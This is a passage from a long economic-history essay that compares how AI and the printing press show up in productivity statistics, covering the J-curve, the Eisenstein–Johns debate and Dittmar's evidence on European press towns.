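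The index values the AI output of 2025 at $31.2 trillion at 2023 prices, more than everything else the country produced, which is hard to believe. On the blog Conversable Economist, Timothy Taylor objects that such a quality index measures what a product can do, while buyers may care less about each further improvement. A product that is twenty times as capable may therefore not be worth twenty times as much to them.

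The surveys support Taylor. The average user's valuation rose by 27 per cent between July 2025 and March 2026 and then slipped, while the production index had been growing more than twentyfold a year. The comparison is imperfect because the index also covers use by firms. But it is the best available check on whether capability has turned into value for users, and so far most of it has not.

Korinek and McKelvey mostly accept this. They write that the link between test scores and economic usefulness is uncertain, and they do not claim that mismeasured AI has moved the headline figures much. Earlier studies of computers and the internet also found that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain weak productivity growth. Korinek, who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey expect AI to be different because it may eventually replace human labour. Earlier digital services needed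 people's time and attention, which limited how much they could add. A technology that does the work itself would not have that limit, and its output would have to be compared with wages instead of with last year's models.

### Gaps in the national accounts

Even a perfect price index for AI would leave gaps in output statistics. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) lists several. OpenAI had about 15.5 million paying subscribers in May 2025 and roughly 400 million weekly users, so most people's use never appears as household spending. When firms use AI, it counts as an input to something else, and surveys of firms' purchases usually group AI with other software. Statisticians value many public services by what they cost, so an AI tool that helps a school teach better for the same money adds nothing to measured output.

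Improvements can even lower measured output. If a chatbot correctly tells a patient that a rash is harmless and the patient doesn't see a doctor, output falls by the price of an appointment, though the patient is no worse off. Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura call this output-saving technical change. A merchant in Gutenberg's time who learned arithmetic from a printed manual instead of a paid teacher would have had a similar effect on output statistics, had they existed.

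Coyle and Poquiz also think that statistics are slow to show a change in how people work. A table of what British industries bought from each other during the Industrial Revolution would have shown more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not that spinning and weaving had moved from cottages to factories. Someone would have had to count factories and urban textile workers to see that. The change eventually raised output enough for any statistic to record it, but by then the factory system was well established.

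### Gains that arrive late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. They had no clear effect on American productivity until the mid-1990s. Dittmar compares this Solow paradox with the missing effect of printing on European incomes, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe AI as a modern case of it.

The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in 1990, based on electric motors. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but productivity in American factories surged only in the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to every machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines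 in the order of the work, in lighter, single-story buildings. This required new factories and new ways of managing them, and few owners would scrap a building that still worked.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson based a claim about measurement, the productivity J-curve, on this kind of delay. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. To use a new technology well, it moves ten of them off production for two years to redesign jobs, clean up records and train colleagues.

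| Stage | Workers making the product | Workers reorganising | Recorded output | Output including reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Two years of change | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| After | 100 | 0 | 115 | 115 |

During the change, recorded productivity drops by 10 per cent. The ten workers have produced a better way of running the firm, but statisticians count their hours as an input and don't count this improvement as output. National accounts treat software and research as investment but miss most of this kind of work.

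Afterwards the error reverses. Recorded output is 15 per cent higher than at the start. If the firm's investment of 20 years of work earns 15 per cent a year, three of the 15 extra units are a return on it and only 12 come from greater efficiency. Because the investment never entered the accounts, the statistics count all 15 as a gain in total factor productivity. Measured productivity therefore first dips below its true level and then rises above it, forming a J-shaped curve.

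At first, a technology with no effect looks much the same as one whose gains come later. Ilian Mihov's calculation that American total factor productivity was falling in 2026 fits the downward part of a J-curve, but it fits equally well if firms have bought a lot of equipment that does little. More national data of the same kind will not show which explanation is right until productivity either rises or fails to rise.

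Evidence about the hidden investment could settle the question sooner. To hide a gain of 2 per cent in national output, unrecorded reorganisation would have to take up about 2 per cent of output, or something like one worker in 50. That much work should be visible in how people spend their working day. Coyle and Poquiz recommend asking workers which tasks they do, how long each takes and what tools they use, and such surveys could show whether firms are reorganising around AI. If the surveys find that people use chatbots to write the same reports in the same departments, the J-curve is a poor explanation for flat productivity.

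Another test compares firms by when they began to change. If the delay is real, firms that reorganise heavily should have weak recorded productivity now and strong productivity in a few years, and early starters should recover before late ones. If AI has little effect, the early starters will not pull ahead. This comparison needs records for individual firms, as the comparison for printing needs records for individual cities. Well-run firms may be quicker both to adopt AI and to grow, so the comparison would still have to allow for that.

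The price of AI may be a third sign. Korinek and McKelvey expect that if AI becomes a close substitute for workers, buyers will compare its price with wages, and the price of a given level of AI capability will fall more slowly. Output could then pick up quite suddenly. A central bank that watched only GDP would have little warning, but monthly prices for AI services are already available.

Anyone who argues that the gains are delayed also has to say how long the delay will last, because a prediction with no date can never be proved wrong. Computers and electric motors each took a few decades to raise productivity, within the working lives of people who had seen them arrive. English productivity began to grow 150 years after Gutenberg. By then everyone who had reorganised a workshop or school around the first printed books was long dead, and their investments had either produced returns or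 worn out. Books were such a small part of the economy that it is hard to find enough unmeasured investment to produce a J-curve, except perhaps in schooling, where pupils spent years learning to read and no series counted that time as investment. So a delay as long as printing's needs a different mechanism, in which cheap books changed what people learned, what they learned changed how they worked or governed themselves, and those changes raised output generations later. Each of those steps would have left its own evidence well before 1600.

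## The view that changed institutions and beliefs are the main effect

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) gave the fullest account of the steps that could connect cheap books to later change. She wrote mostly about scholars who read Latin, a group too small to move national income. She studied how replacing copyists with printers changed the way these scholars kept, compared and corrected what they knew. She called the press "an agent" of change in Western Europe, one among several, and hoped to explain "why many variables, long present, began to interact in new ways".

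### How printing changed the handling of ideas

*Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (Eisenstein, 1968) begins with the number of books, estimating that a hard-working copyist finished about two a year. At that rate, the twenty books that the clerk in Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales* longed for would have kept ten copyists busy for a year. By 1500 one printer could supply twenty such clerks. Scholars could compare many books at home instead of travelling between libraries, and they noticed where the books disagreed. For example, printers issued both Ptolemy's second-century maps and medieval world maps, and the contradictions encouraged people to draw better ones.

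Printing also spread errors. Before 1500, printers issued fifteen editions of writings credited to Hermes Trismegistus, a legendary Egyptian sage. Many more editions followed before scholars showed that the collection dated from the third century AD.

Printing also made copies more alike, so readers far apart could discuss the same page, diagram or table. A printer's mistake could reach many readers. The English authorities fined the printers of a 1631 Bible that left "not" out of the commandment against adultery. But corrections could spread in the same way. In the sixteenth century Erasmus could publish a list of errors in one of his books, but Jerome, who translated the Bible into Latin around the year 400, could not have done this because every handwritten copy contained different errors.

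Printers competed to make books easier to use by adding title pages, page numbers, indexes and cross-references. Extracts from Eisenstein's book that Dominique Meeùs collected in *Elizabeth Eisenstein, The printing press as an agent of change, 1980* describe a 1595 catalogue by the London bookseller Andrew Maunsell. It listed over 6,000 titles by the author's surname and put divinity, the sciences and the humanities in separate parts. Maunsell boasted that, unlike earlier compilers, he had not mixed the subjects or filed authors by first name.

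Eisenstein thought the most important mechanism was preservation, which she called typographical fixity. Manuscripts burned, rotted or wore out, and copyists introduced new errors. One of her examples is *On the Nature of Things*, a Roman poem by Lucretius about a world made of atoms. The book hunter Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript of it in 1417. That manuscript later disappeared, but a copy survived, a printer published the poem in 1473, and thirty more editions followed by 1600. The example is weaker than it looks, because two ninth-century manuscripts of the poem still exist in Leiden. Printing probably did more for the poem's readership than for its survival. The historian Ada Palmer, interviewed in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird* (2026), says that about two dozen people could read the poem when Poggio found it, compared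 with 30,000 a hundred years later. The 30,000 figure looks like 30 editions of 1,000 copies each, so it may count books instead of readers.

Printing also allowed knowledge to accumulate from one edition to the next. The Antwerp mapmaker Abraham Ortelius published an atlas in 1570 and asked readers to send corrections. Within three years he had enough new maps to issue a 17-map supplement. By his death in 1598, publishers had brought out at least 28 editions of the atlas in five languages.

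A simple model shows how much correction matters. Suppose that each new version of a text adds *k* errors, and that whoever prepares it corrects a share *c* of the errors already there. Then

errors in the next version = (1 − *c*) × errors in this version + *k*,

and after many versions the number of errors settles at *k* / *c*. With 10 new errors each time and no correction, a text has 100 errors after ten rounds of copying, and the number keeps growing. If editors correct half of the old errors each time, the number never passes 20. Scribes corrected errors too, but a scribe's correction improved one copy and a printer's could improve a thousand. In these terms, Eisenstein's claim is that printing raised *c*.

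### Tycho Brahe and the rival tables

Astronomy is a good place to look for such an effect, because astronomers can check a prediction against the sky. In the sixteenth century, as Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* explains, they predicted planetary positions from tables calculated from a theory. The Alfonsine Tables used Ptolemy's theory, which put the Earth at the centre. Erasmus Reinhold based the Prutenic Tables of 1551 on the work of Copernicus, who put the Sun there.

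The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe later wrote that, as a student in Leipzig, he had discovered that the planets agreed with neither set of tables. He spent the rest of his life making better observations. According to the University of Cambridge's *Tycho Brahe and Astronomical Tables*, he had catalogued 777 stars by 1592, in the first new catalogue known to the Latin West since Ptolemy's. Johannes Kepler used Tycho's data for the Rudolphine Tables of 1627, whose predictions were generally about thirty times better than those of earlier tables.

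Eisenstein used Tycho as an example, and printing helps to explain how a student could compare two rival sets of tables. It explains less of the thirtyfold improvement, which took large instruments, assistants, royal money and Kepler's new theory of how planets move. Tycho also still relied on handwritten books. In 1598 and 1599 he sent manuscript copies of a catalogue of 1,000 stars to possible patrons, and the catalogue did not appear in print until 1627.

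Copernicus's early influence looks small if historians count editions of his book, but larger if they count the people who relied on his calculations. The French book historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin pointed out that his main work, published in 1543, had no second edition until 1566. They took this as evidence that printing did not speed up the acceptance of new ideas. Eisenstein replied that astronomers widely used Reinhold's tables, which drew on Copernicus's work and came out only eight years after it.

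### Johns's objection

In *The nature of the book* (1998), the historian Adrian Johns objected that early printed books were not reliable. Printers pirated each other's work and made many mistakes, and even copies of one edition could differ. The printers of Shakespeare's First Folio of 1623 corrected pages while the press was running and used both the corrected and the uncorrected sheets.

Johns argued that readers came to trust books because people worked to make some of them trustworthy. In a passage reproduced in *The Royal Society and the Profession of Knowledge*, he lists some of their methods. Writers formed groups that might license books themselves. They founded learned periodicals, whose rules could limit the power of printers and booksellers. They also tried to influence how people read, so that readers would debate without quarrelling.

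Johns also used Tycho as an example. Williams (2004), in the graduate paper *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*, summarises Johns's argument that Tycho struggled to control his own texts, and that preservation therefore came from "printing put to use in particular ways". Tycho built a press and a paper mill on the island where he worked, which suggests that he did not expect ordinary printers to serve him well.

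The two historians debated the matter in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. Williams reports that Eisenstein accused Johns of treating the shift from handwriting to print as inconsequential. She also thought he confused the spread of print shops in the fifteenth century with the industrialisation of printing four hundred years later. Johns answered that he too considered the beginning of print culture one of the most important episodes in Western history, and that he meant to supplement her book.

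Eisenstein and Johns disagreed less about the facts than this suggests. Eisenstein had already accepted in 1968 that early printers produced many variants and errors. She argued that print let people locate an error precisely and tell scattered readers about it. The scholar Peter Stallybrass writes that most people in the field believe Johns discredited her thesis, but he argues that her main claim is even stronger than she made it.

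The model of errors makes the disagreement easier to test. If Eisenstein is right, *c* should rise soon after presses arrive, in many subjects and in places with no learned society. If Johns is right, *c* should vary a great deal between printers working at the same time, stay low in pirated editions, and rise mainly where licensers, journals and societies appear, such as the Royal Society of London, which dates from 1660. A historian could count how many known errors each printer removed in successive editions of the same works, both authorised and pirated. Ortelius's atlas fits both accounts, because he was an unusually careful editor and printing gave him readers across Europe who could write back.

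Eisenstein doubted that anyone could measure printing's wider effects on thought. In *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*, she wrote that theories about changed learning and attitudes do not lend themselves to simple formulations that historians can easily test. She also pointed out that there were no output figures for the last fifty years before printing. Buringh and Van Zanden's later estimates partly fill that gap, but they cover only the number of books.

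### Places that printed without the same upheaval

Eisenstein deliberately left Asia, Eastern Europe, the Near East and the Americas out of her book. If printing by itself produces the changes she described, similar changes should have followed in other places that had printing.

China had movable type by about 1000, according to *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024), a set of lecture slides. The usual account credits Bi Sheng, who made type from baked clay in the 1040s. Chinese printers still printed mainly from carved wooden blocks until the nineteenth century. A printer with movable type needed thousands of different characters, whereas a carver could cut a page once, store the block and print more copies when buyers wanted them.

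So movable type is the wrong thing to compare. Woodblocks also produce identical copies in large numbers, so China had most of Eisenstein's mechanisms centuries before Europe. From the tenth century, Chinese governments used woodblocks to print official editions of the Confucian classics, which candidates for the civil service examinations had to master. Printing changed Chinese scholarship and brought books to more people, but it seems to have strengthened the central institutions of learning and government, while in Europe it helped people challenge the Church.

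Korean printers were casting metal type by 1377, the date of the oldest surviving book printed with it. From 1403 the royal court ran its own foundry and issued small editions, mostly in classical Chinese for officials and scholars. Commercial printers played little part for a long time. Korea therefore had metal type without large numbers of cheap books, which suggests that the technology does not produce them without a market.

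The Ottoman empire raises a different problem, because printers worked there for more than two centuries before any of them served Muslim readers. Jewish refugees from Spain set up a Hebrew press in Istanbul around 1493. Armenian printers followed in 1567 and Greek printers in 1627. Ibrahim Müteferrika, an official born in Hungary, did not get the sultan's permission to print in Arabic script until 1727, and the permission excluded religious works. He published 17 titles before he died in the 1740s, and his press then stood mostly idle until the 1780s.

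Technical difficulty cannot explain the whole delay, since printers in Italy were using Arabic type by 1514. European travellers reported that sultans had forbidden Muslims to print, but historians dispute whether the ban existed. Other explanations include the interests of scribes and religious scholars, and low demand for printed books among readers who valued fine handwriting. The small output after 1727 suggests that lack of permission was not the only obstacle.

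Governments and readers influenced whether printing spread and what printers produced, so a comparison between these countries is partly a comparison of their politics and doesn't isolate the effects of printing. But the cases are still evidence against the claim that printing has the same effects everywhere.

### What the press needed

A conditional version of Eisenstein's claim fits the evidence better. Printing changed institutions and beliefs most where printers competed for many buyers and no single authority could control all the printers.

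Western Europe met both conditions. When the Catholic Church banned a book, the ban also advertised it, and printers outside Catholic territory could supply the demand. Meeùs notes from Eisenstein's book that it was easier to print a forbidden work in the Netherlands and smuggle it into France than to print it secretly in France. Even Catholic rulers weakened Rome's control. Philip II of Spain had the Antwerp printer Christophe Plantin produce prayer books for his clergy, which avoided payments to a rival firm that held the papal concession. A later section covers studies of the Reformation that test the effect of such competition city by city.

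Printers also needed a way to sell their books. Palmer argues that fifteenth-century Europe had few networks for distributing mass-produced goods, and that printing became profitable only in the 1490s, once printers in Venice could hand a few copies to each of many ships' captains and others could trade stock at book fairs. Some of her details are doubtful, such as her claim that Gutenberg sold about seven of his 300 Bibles and went bankrupt. In March 1455 the future Pope Pius II wrote that buyers were said to be ready for every copy, and Gutenberg lost his press in a lawsuit with his investor, Johann Fust, whose firm then prospered. Her general point about distribution agrees with Dittmar's evidence that books were very expensive to transport.

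The conditional claim is easier to measure for languages. Eisenstein drew on the historian S. H. Steinberg, who found that small languages tended to keep a literature if someone had printed a Bible, a catechism or a reading primer in them during the sixteenth century. Without one, a language often survived only as a spoken dialect. Historians could test this across dozens of languages by counting such books and later publications. They would have to allow for the churches and rulers who chose which languages to print, because a language with powerful supporters might have survived anyway.

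### Large AI models as cultural and social technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, apply a similar view to AI. They describe a cultural technology as one that gives people access to what others have learned. Shalizi (2025), a coauthor of that paper, defines it more narrowly as a technology that changes how culture passes from one mind to another. Writing and printing do this, and so do large models, which learn statistical patterns from huge collections of human writing and images and use them to produce new text and images.

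Social technologies coordinate large numbers of people by simplifying information. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and an election result does the same for opinions. Farrell and colleagues include GDP among these summaries, all of which leave things out, sometimes with serious consequences. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. Large models also summarise and leave things out, but their users can ask for the result in almost any form. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is, in effect, drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

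On this view, AI could change society in ways that output measures would miss. Models are most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare ones, so they might make culture more uniform. They might also help people find connections between fields that no single person knows. The firms that distribute information could gain at the expense of the people who produce it. Farrell and colleagues also expect new institutions to matter, as editors, peer review and libel law did for print. They stress that such institutions came from long and deliberate effort, which is close to Johns's view of how readers came to trust books.

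Their claim that large models are not agents, and that making them bigger would not change this, now looks doubtful, because the work that Carollo and colleagues cite shows models completing ever longer software tasks. A printed book cannot carry out a task by itself, so print is a poor guide to the effects of AI that can. The comparison is stronger when people use models to find, summarise and rewrite information. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi still group AI with markets and bureaucracies. They say its consequences are impossible to predict and propose that researchers map them as they happen.

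Palmer is more willing to discuss timing. She describes printing as one revolution that hit Europe in waves over 150 years. Printers began to make money in the 1490s, pamphlets spread news from the 1510s, and newspapers came later. She likewise sees computers, the internet, mobile phones and AI as successive uses of one technology, and thinks the timescales are quite similar.

A forecast based on this comparison depends heavily on the starting date. If the present revolution began with the computers of the 1940s, AI has arrived about eighty years in, at a stage equivalent to the 1530s, with seventy years of upheaval still to come. If it began with the chatbots of 2022, the present is equivalent to the mid-1450s. Palmer's own views on speed also differ. Palmer (2023), in *We are an information revolution species*, expected the present revolution to be faster than Gutenberg's. Consumers' spending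 on AI tools supports that, since printers took about forty years to make money, although this spending is revenue, not profit.

### The missing common unit

The most serious problem with this view is that, unlike the output view, it has no common unit. Nobody can add a better planetary table to a stronger national language and compare the total with the effect of the steam engine. Without such a total, a historian can always find some changes after a new technology and call them a transformation.

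Parts of Eisenstein's argument are very hard to refute because they accept movement in either direction. She wrote that printing intensified both religious devotion and secular interests, and that it spread both enlightenment and mystification. Each claim may be true, since different people bought different books. Farrell and colleagues concede that a new cultural technology such as Wikipedia may have only limited effects, but they offer no measure for predicting whether a technology's effects will be limited like Wikipedia's or large like the printing press's.

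People's impressions at the time do not provide a unit of measurement either. Palmer observes that every decade in every period seems fast when historians examine it closely, and that people in 1506 were already nostalgic for 1490. If people always feel that they live in a time of rapid change, historians cannot use that feeling to tell a transformative technology from an ordinary one.

Even without a common unit, historians can show that printing changed one thing, such as the rate at which editors corrected errors, if they compare similar places and say beforehand which direction of change would support the claim. This method cannot show whether printing had a larger effect than the plough, but it can keep historians from selecting only the changes that fit their claim. Anyone who applies this view to AI should write down which institutions and beliefs to watch, and how much change would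 count, before looking at the results.

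## Commerce: did printing make cities grow?

National totals could miss a large effect of printing on towns, because most Europeans lived in the countryside. If there was such an effect, towns with a press should have outgrown similar towns without one, and only after the press arrived. Dittmar looked for this pattern in the populations of European towns between 1300 and 1800. His main finding was that towns with a press by 1500 grew 60 per cent faster over the next century than otherwise similar towns.

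### Towns with and without a press

Dittmar identified the towns that had a press by combining two histories of printing with a British Library catalogue of nearly 28,000 books from before 1501. The population figures come from Paul Bairoch and colleagues, who used censuses, tax records and archaeology to estimate the size of each town, including its suburbs, once a century until 1700. A town's growth in the sixteenth century is therefore the difference between two modern estimates.

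In the sixteenth century, the 135 towns with a press grew on average by 0.20 log points more than the 319 without, weighting each town by its size. Growth in log points is the natural logarithm of the later population divided by the earlier one. If two towns start at the same size, a gap of 0.20 log points leaves the faster-growing one 22 per cent larger. The gap varied a great deal between countries.

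| Country | Towns with a press | Growth advantage, 1500–1600 (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| England | 2 | 0.95 |
| Spain | 19 | 0.51 |
| France | 21 | 0.16 |
| Germany | 27 | 0.04 |
| Italy | 34 | 0.02 |
| Netherlands | 9 | −0.19 |
| All 14 countries | 135 | 0.20 |

Germany and Italy had 61 of the 135 press towns, and in both countries there was almost no gap in growth between towns with presses and towns without. The large gap in England comes from only two press towns, one of them London.

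These averages also reflect printers' preference for big towns, which tended to grow slowly. So Dittmar ran regressions, which estimate the effect of a press while holding other measured traits constant. These included a town's population and country, its access to the sea or a river, any Roman origins, whether it had a university or was a capital, and, as a measure of institutions, an index of how secure property was in its region. The table gives a range of two standard errors either side of each estimate.

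| Period | Advantage of press towns (log points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1400–1500 | 0.07 | −0.09 to 0.23 |
| 1500–1600 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.31 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| 1500–1800 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.48 |

An advantage of 0.19 log points means 21 per cent more people by 1600. Dittmar concludes from the first row that press towns had no head start, but the evidence for this is a little weaker than that because the range for 1400–1500 includes 0.19. The first row also covers some years of printing, since the average press opened in 1476.

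A stricter test uses the 202 towns with a population estimate for every century from 1300 to 1800, and compares each town's growth in one century with its own growth in others. This removes the effect of anything permanent about a town, such as a good harbour. Press towns had a growth advantage of 0.34 log points in the sixteenth century, with a standard error of 0.15. Their estimated advantages in the next two centuries, 0.13 and 0.19, were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

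Most of the sixteenth-century advantage of towns with presses came from ports. The estimated effect of a press was 1.39 log points in ports, which made them four times as large as they would otherwise have been. In other towns it was 0.10, with a standard error of 0.15. Only 16 of the 83 press towns in this sample were ports, but on these figures they account for about three quarters of the average effect.

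If printing helped merchants, we would expect a large effect in ports, which could trade cheaply by water and so had the most to gain from better commercial skills. Ports were also less likely than other towns to get a press (36 per cent did, against 43 per cent), so printers weren't favouring them. But a fourfold difference is hard to believe as the effect of a printing shop, and with so few ports, a handful that boomed for other reasons could produce it. Atlantic ports did well in the sixteenth century, although Dittmar finds that they had no extra advantage over other ports once printing is taken into account.

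### Distance from Mainz

Printers chose where to settle. If they were good at spotting towns that were about to grow, press towns would have grown faster even if printing had no effect. Dittmar tried to get around this by using distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only by affecting who gets the technology. The secret of casting type spread through printers trained in Gutenberg's circle, so a town near Mainz was more likely to get a press than a similar town far away.

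The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how distance affected the chance of getting a press. Doubling a town's distance from Mainz lowered the chance by about 4 percentage points.
2. Estimate how distance affected growth after 1500. Doubling the distance lowered growth by about 2 log points in a hundred, or 0.02.
3. Divide the second number by the first. If a 4-point lower chance of a press is the only reason why distant towns grew by 0.02 less, then a press must be worth 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.5 log points.

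The unrounded estimate is 0.58 log points, or 78 per cent more people by 1600. The abstract's 60 per cent is probably the same estimate with log points read as percentages, since Dittmar's VoxEU summary gives the instrumental-variable estimate as 60 points. The standard error is 0.29, so plausible values range from almost no effect to a tripling of population.

Distance from Mainz can be used to estimate printing's effect on city growth only if it affected which towns got a press. It clearly did before 1500. Among German-speaking towns after 1517, those near Mainz were no longer more likely to get one. This fits the idea that distance mattered while printing techniques were secret, because by then they were becoming more widely known.

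Distance from Mainz must also have been connected with growth only through printing. This is much harder to establish, since Mainz is on the Rhine, one of Europe's great trade routes. Dittmar held latitude, longitude, rivers and ports constant, and found that towns near Mainz were no larger in 1500 than towns far away and no likelier to have had a university in 1450. They had also not grown significantly faster before 1500. But the estimated effect of distance on growth was −0.05 in the fifteenth century and −0.03 in the sixteenth. The earlier effect is, if anything, larger, and is not statistically significant only because its estimate is four times as uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, which compared towns within the same country, found an effect of the opposite sign for the fifteenth century, which was also not significant. So we can't really tell from the data whether towns near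 Mainz were already growing faster before Gutenberg.

Dittmar also repeated the exercise with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant result. These results are less informative than they look because the estimates range from −14.25 to 2.21, as happens when an instrument barely predicts which cities got a press. It would be more useful to know whether distance from Amsterdam or Venice predicts growth directly. Distance from Wittenberg, Luther's town, might also capture the spread of Protestantism, but adding it to the regressions left the effect of distance from Mainz unchanged.

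### Clocks and monasteries

Later work has identified other reasons why some towns got a press. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021), in *A time to print, a time to reform*, found that towns with a public mechanical clock were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500. Clocks and presses both required fine mechanical skills, which are an example of upper-tail human capital, the knowledge and skill of the most highly educated people.

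Monasteries wanted books, and towns with many monasteries adopted printing at more than twice the rate of towns with few, as Wegmueller and Sussman (2025) found in *Tradition Meets Innovation*. They studied the Holy Roman Empire, which covered Germany and some of its neighbours. Doucette (2025), in *The Dominican Order and the Printing Press*, found that towns with a Dominican monastery before Gutenberg were more than twice as likely to adopt the press, and argues that printing suited the order's missionary aims.

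These findings undermine the idea that chance largely decided where printers settled, for which Dittmar cites several historians. They matter most for the ordinary comparison between towns, which doesn't control for clocks or monasteries. Clocks are the bigger concern, because a town full of skilled mechanics might well have grown without a press. If 60 per cent of press towns had a clock and only 30 per cent of other towns did, a clock would have to raise a town's growth by 0.19 / 0.3 = 0.63 log points to produce the whole gap of 0.19. That would make the town almost 90 per cent larger by 1600 than it would otherwise have been. This seems too large an effect for clocks alone, but a town that could afford a clock probably had other advantages.

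Dittmar did check two related explanations. Printers were no more likely to settle near paper mills or, in German-speaking areas, near metalworking districts or iron mills. Neither check resolves the question about clocks, since making iron and repairing a clock are quite different skills.

Clocks and monasteries are a problem for the instrument only if they were more common near Mainz, which existing datasets would make easy to check. Monasteries might provide a second instrument, since it is hard to see why a religious house founded before 1450 would have made a town grow after 1500. One weakness is that friars who lived on alms preferred towns that were already busy. If two instruments based on such different reasoning gave similar answers, the case for printing would be a good deal stronger.

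### Neighbouring towns

Another problem is that nearby towns tend to resemble each other. If rich towns cluster together, a hundred towns may contain only as much information as ten independent ones, and ordinary significance tests will produce far too many false positives. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, showed this by simulating pairs of unrelated patterns on a map, each varying smoothly from place to place, and testing whether one predicted the other at 200 random points. Normally a t statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of about 2 counts as significant. When the similarity between places faded over a tenth of the map's width, the correct threshold was 2.8. When it faded over three tenths, the threshold was 5.5.

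In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) re-tested 30 published studies that link the distant past to later outcomes. After they allowed for broad geographical trends and for similarity between neighbouring places, only two of the 30 main results remained significant at the 5 per cent level, and two more at the 10 per cent level.

Neither paper covers Dittmar's towns, and there seems to be no published re-test of his results. The t statistics give a rough idea of how those results might hold up. The ordinary estimate for 1500–1600 has a t statistic of about 3.2, which would pass only the milder of Kelly's thresholds. The estimate from the instrument has one of 2.0, which would pass neither. This comparison is too harsh in one respect, because Dittmar made some allowance for similarity between towns in the same country, and Kelly's thresholds apply to tests that make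 none.

The instrument, distance from Mainz, is the more vulnerable of the two because it varies very smoothly across the map. Conley and Kelly's simplest correction for regional data adds latitude, longitude, their squares and their product to the regression. Dittmar included all of these except the squares, which would probably absorb much of the remaining variation in distance from Mainz. Still, results about city growth sometimes hold up. One of the 27 studies that Kelly tested found that French towns with more subscribers to Diderot's *Encyclopédie* grew faster between 1750 and 1800, and artificial patterns almost never predicted that growth better than the subscriptions did.

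### Merchants' manuals

Dittmar argues that presses drew thousands of people to towns by helping merchants learn to calculate. A merchant with partners abroad had to convert currencies, work out interest and divide profits. If one partner put in 300 ducats, another put in 200, and the venture made 100, the first was owed 60 and the second 40. The sums became hard when partners invested for different lengths of time, in several currencies and with a loan, and mistakes were costly.

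The first known printed book on mathematics, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young people who wanted to go into trade. Gaspar Nicolas, who wrote the first Portuguese one in 1519, said he was printing it because merchants needed it for business with India, Persia and Ethiopia. Printers issued hundreds of commercial arithmetics and other manuals between 1480 and 1550. Some contained ready-made tables of interest, tariffs and transport costs, which the historian Jochen Hoock compares to a pocket calculator.

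Printers also spread double-entry bookkeeping, in which a merchant enters each transaction twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another. If the merchant buys 50 ducats of cloth for cash, the cloth account goes up by 50 and the cash account goes down by 50. Total debits must equal total credits, so many mistakes show up at once. The merchant can also see which lines of business make money. Luca Pacioli published the first printed description in his *Summa* in 1494, and merchants' manuals passed on the main ideas. Where these methods spread beyond the buyers of the books, the gains were spillovers, which Clark's calculation leaves out.

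Dittmar gives several reasons why the gains from printing would stay in towns with presses. One is that books were expensive to move, though perhaps not expensive enough to keep the gains local. Contracts from the late 1500s between printers in Lyon and Poitiers, about 360 kilometres apart, allowed for transport that added 20 per cent to the price, and a merchant who stood to gain much from a manual would surely have paid that. The other reasons are more convincing. People outside printing towns often did not know which books existed. Much of what printers made was pamphlets, price lists and other small items that rarely left town. Print shops also brought scholars, merchants and craftsmen together, and attracted students, translators and paper mills. However, few of these things left records that can be counted. In the sample of 202 towns, the number of books per head had no connection with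 growth once the presence of a press was included. Dittmar takes this as a sign that small items and subject matter were important, but the same result would appear if towns with presses grew because of some other feature they shared.

The subjects of the books provide better evidence for the channel. Dittmar (2013), in *New media, firms, ideas, and growth*, followed more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 towns and identified printers who died prematurely. Their own firms printed much less afterwards, but rivals moved in, competition rose, and the town as a whole printed more. These deaths changed the supply of books for reasons unconnected with a town's prospects, and merchants' manuals were particularly associated with growth. In a later version, *New media, competition and growth* (2015), the link between growth and business education is "uniquely strong", and Dittmar and Seabold confirmed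 a positive link in 2019. The method assumes that whatever killed the printers did not also affect the town, as a plague would have.

Queiró (2018), in *Knowledge and Growth*, used a much larger dataset of 5.5 million library records from ten countries between 1450 and 1800. He compared each town with itself over time, so a permanent feature such as an old monastery could not produce the result. Towns grew faster after they had printed more books, and the link was strongest for books on technology and finance. Books on religion and literature, which made up most of the total, had no reliable link to growth. If printing merely followed prosperity, we would expect prosperous towns to print more of everything, so this difference supports the idea that useful knowledge mattered. But the dataset leaves out Italy, and only 12 per cent of the records give a subject. Technology and business books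 became common only in the eighteenth century, so these results apply more to that period than to the decades after Gutenberg.

### Growth created and growth moved

Even if the estimates above are all correct, they show only that press towns grew faster than other towns, not that printing made Europe as a whole grow. More people died in early modern towns than were born there, so towns grew by attracting migrants, which reduced the population of the places the migrants left.

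Two hypothetical towns, A with a press and B without, each have 10,000 people in 1500. Without printing, each would have 12,000 by 1600.

| What printing does | A in 1600 | B in 1600 | Gap in growth | Extra townspeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,000 | 12,000 | none | none |
| Draws 2,000 villagers to A | 14,000 | 12,000 | 20 points | 2,000 |
| Draws 1,000 people from B to A | 13,000 | 11,000 | 20 points | none |
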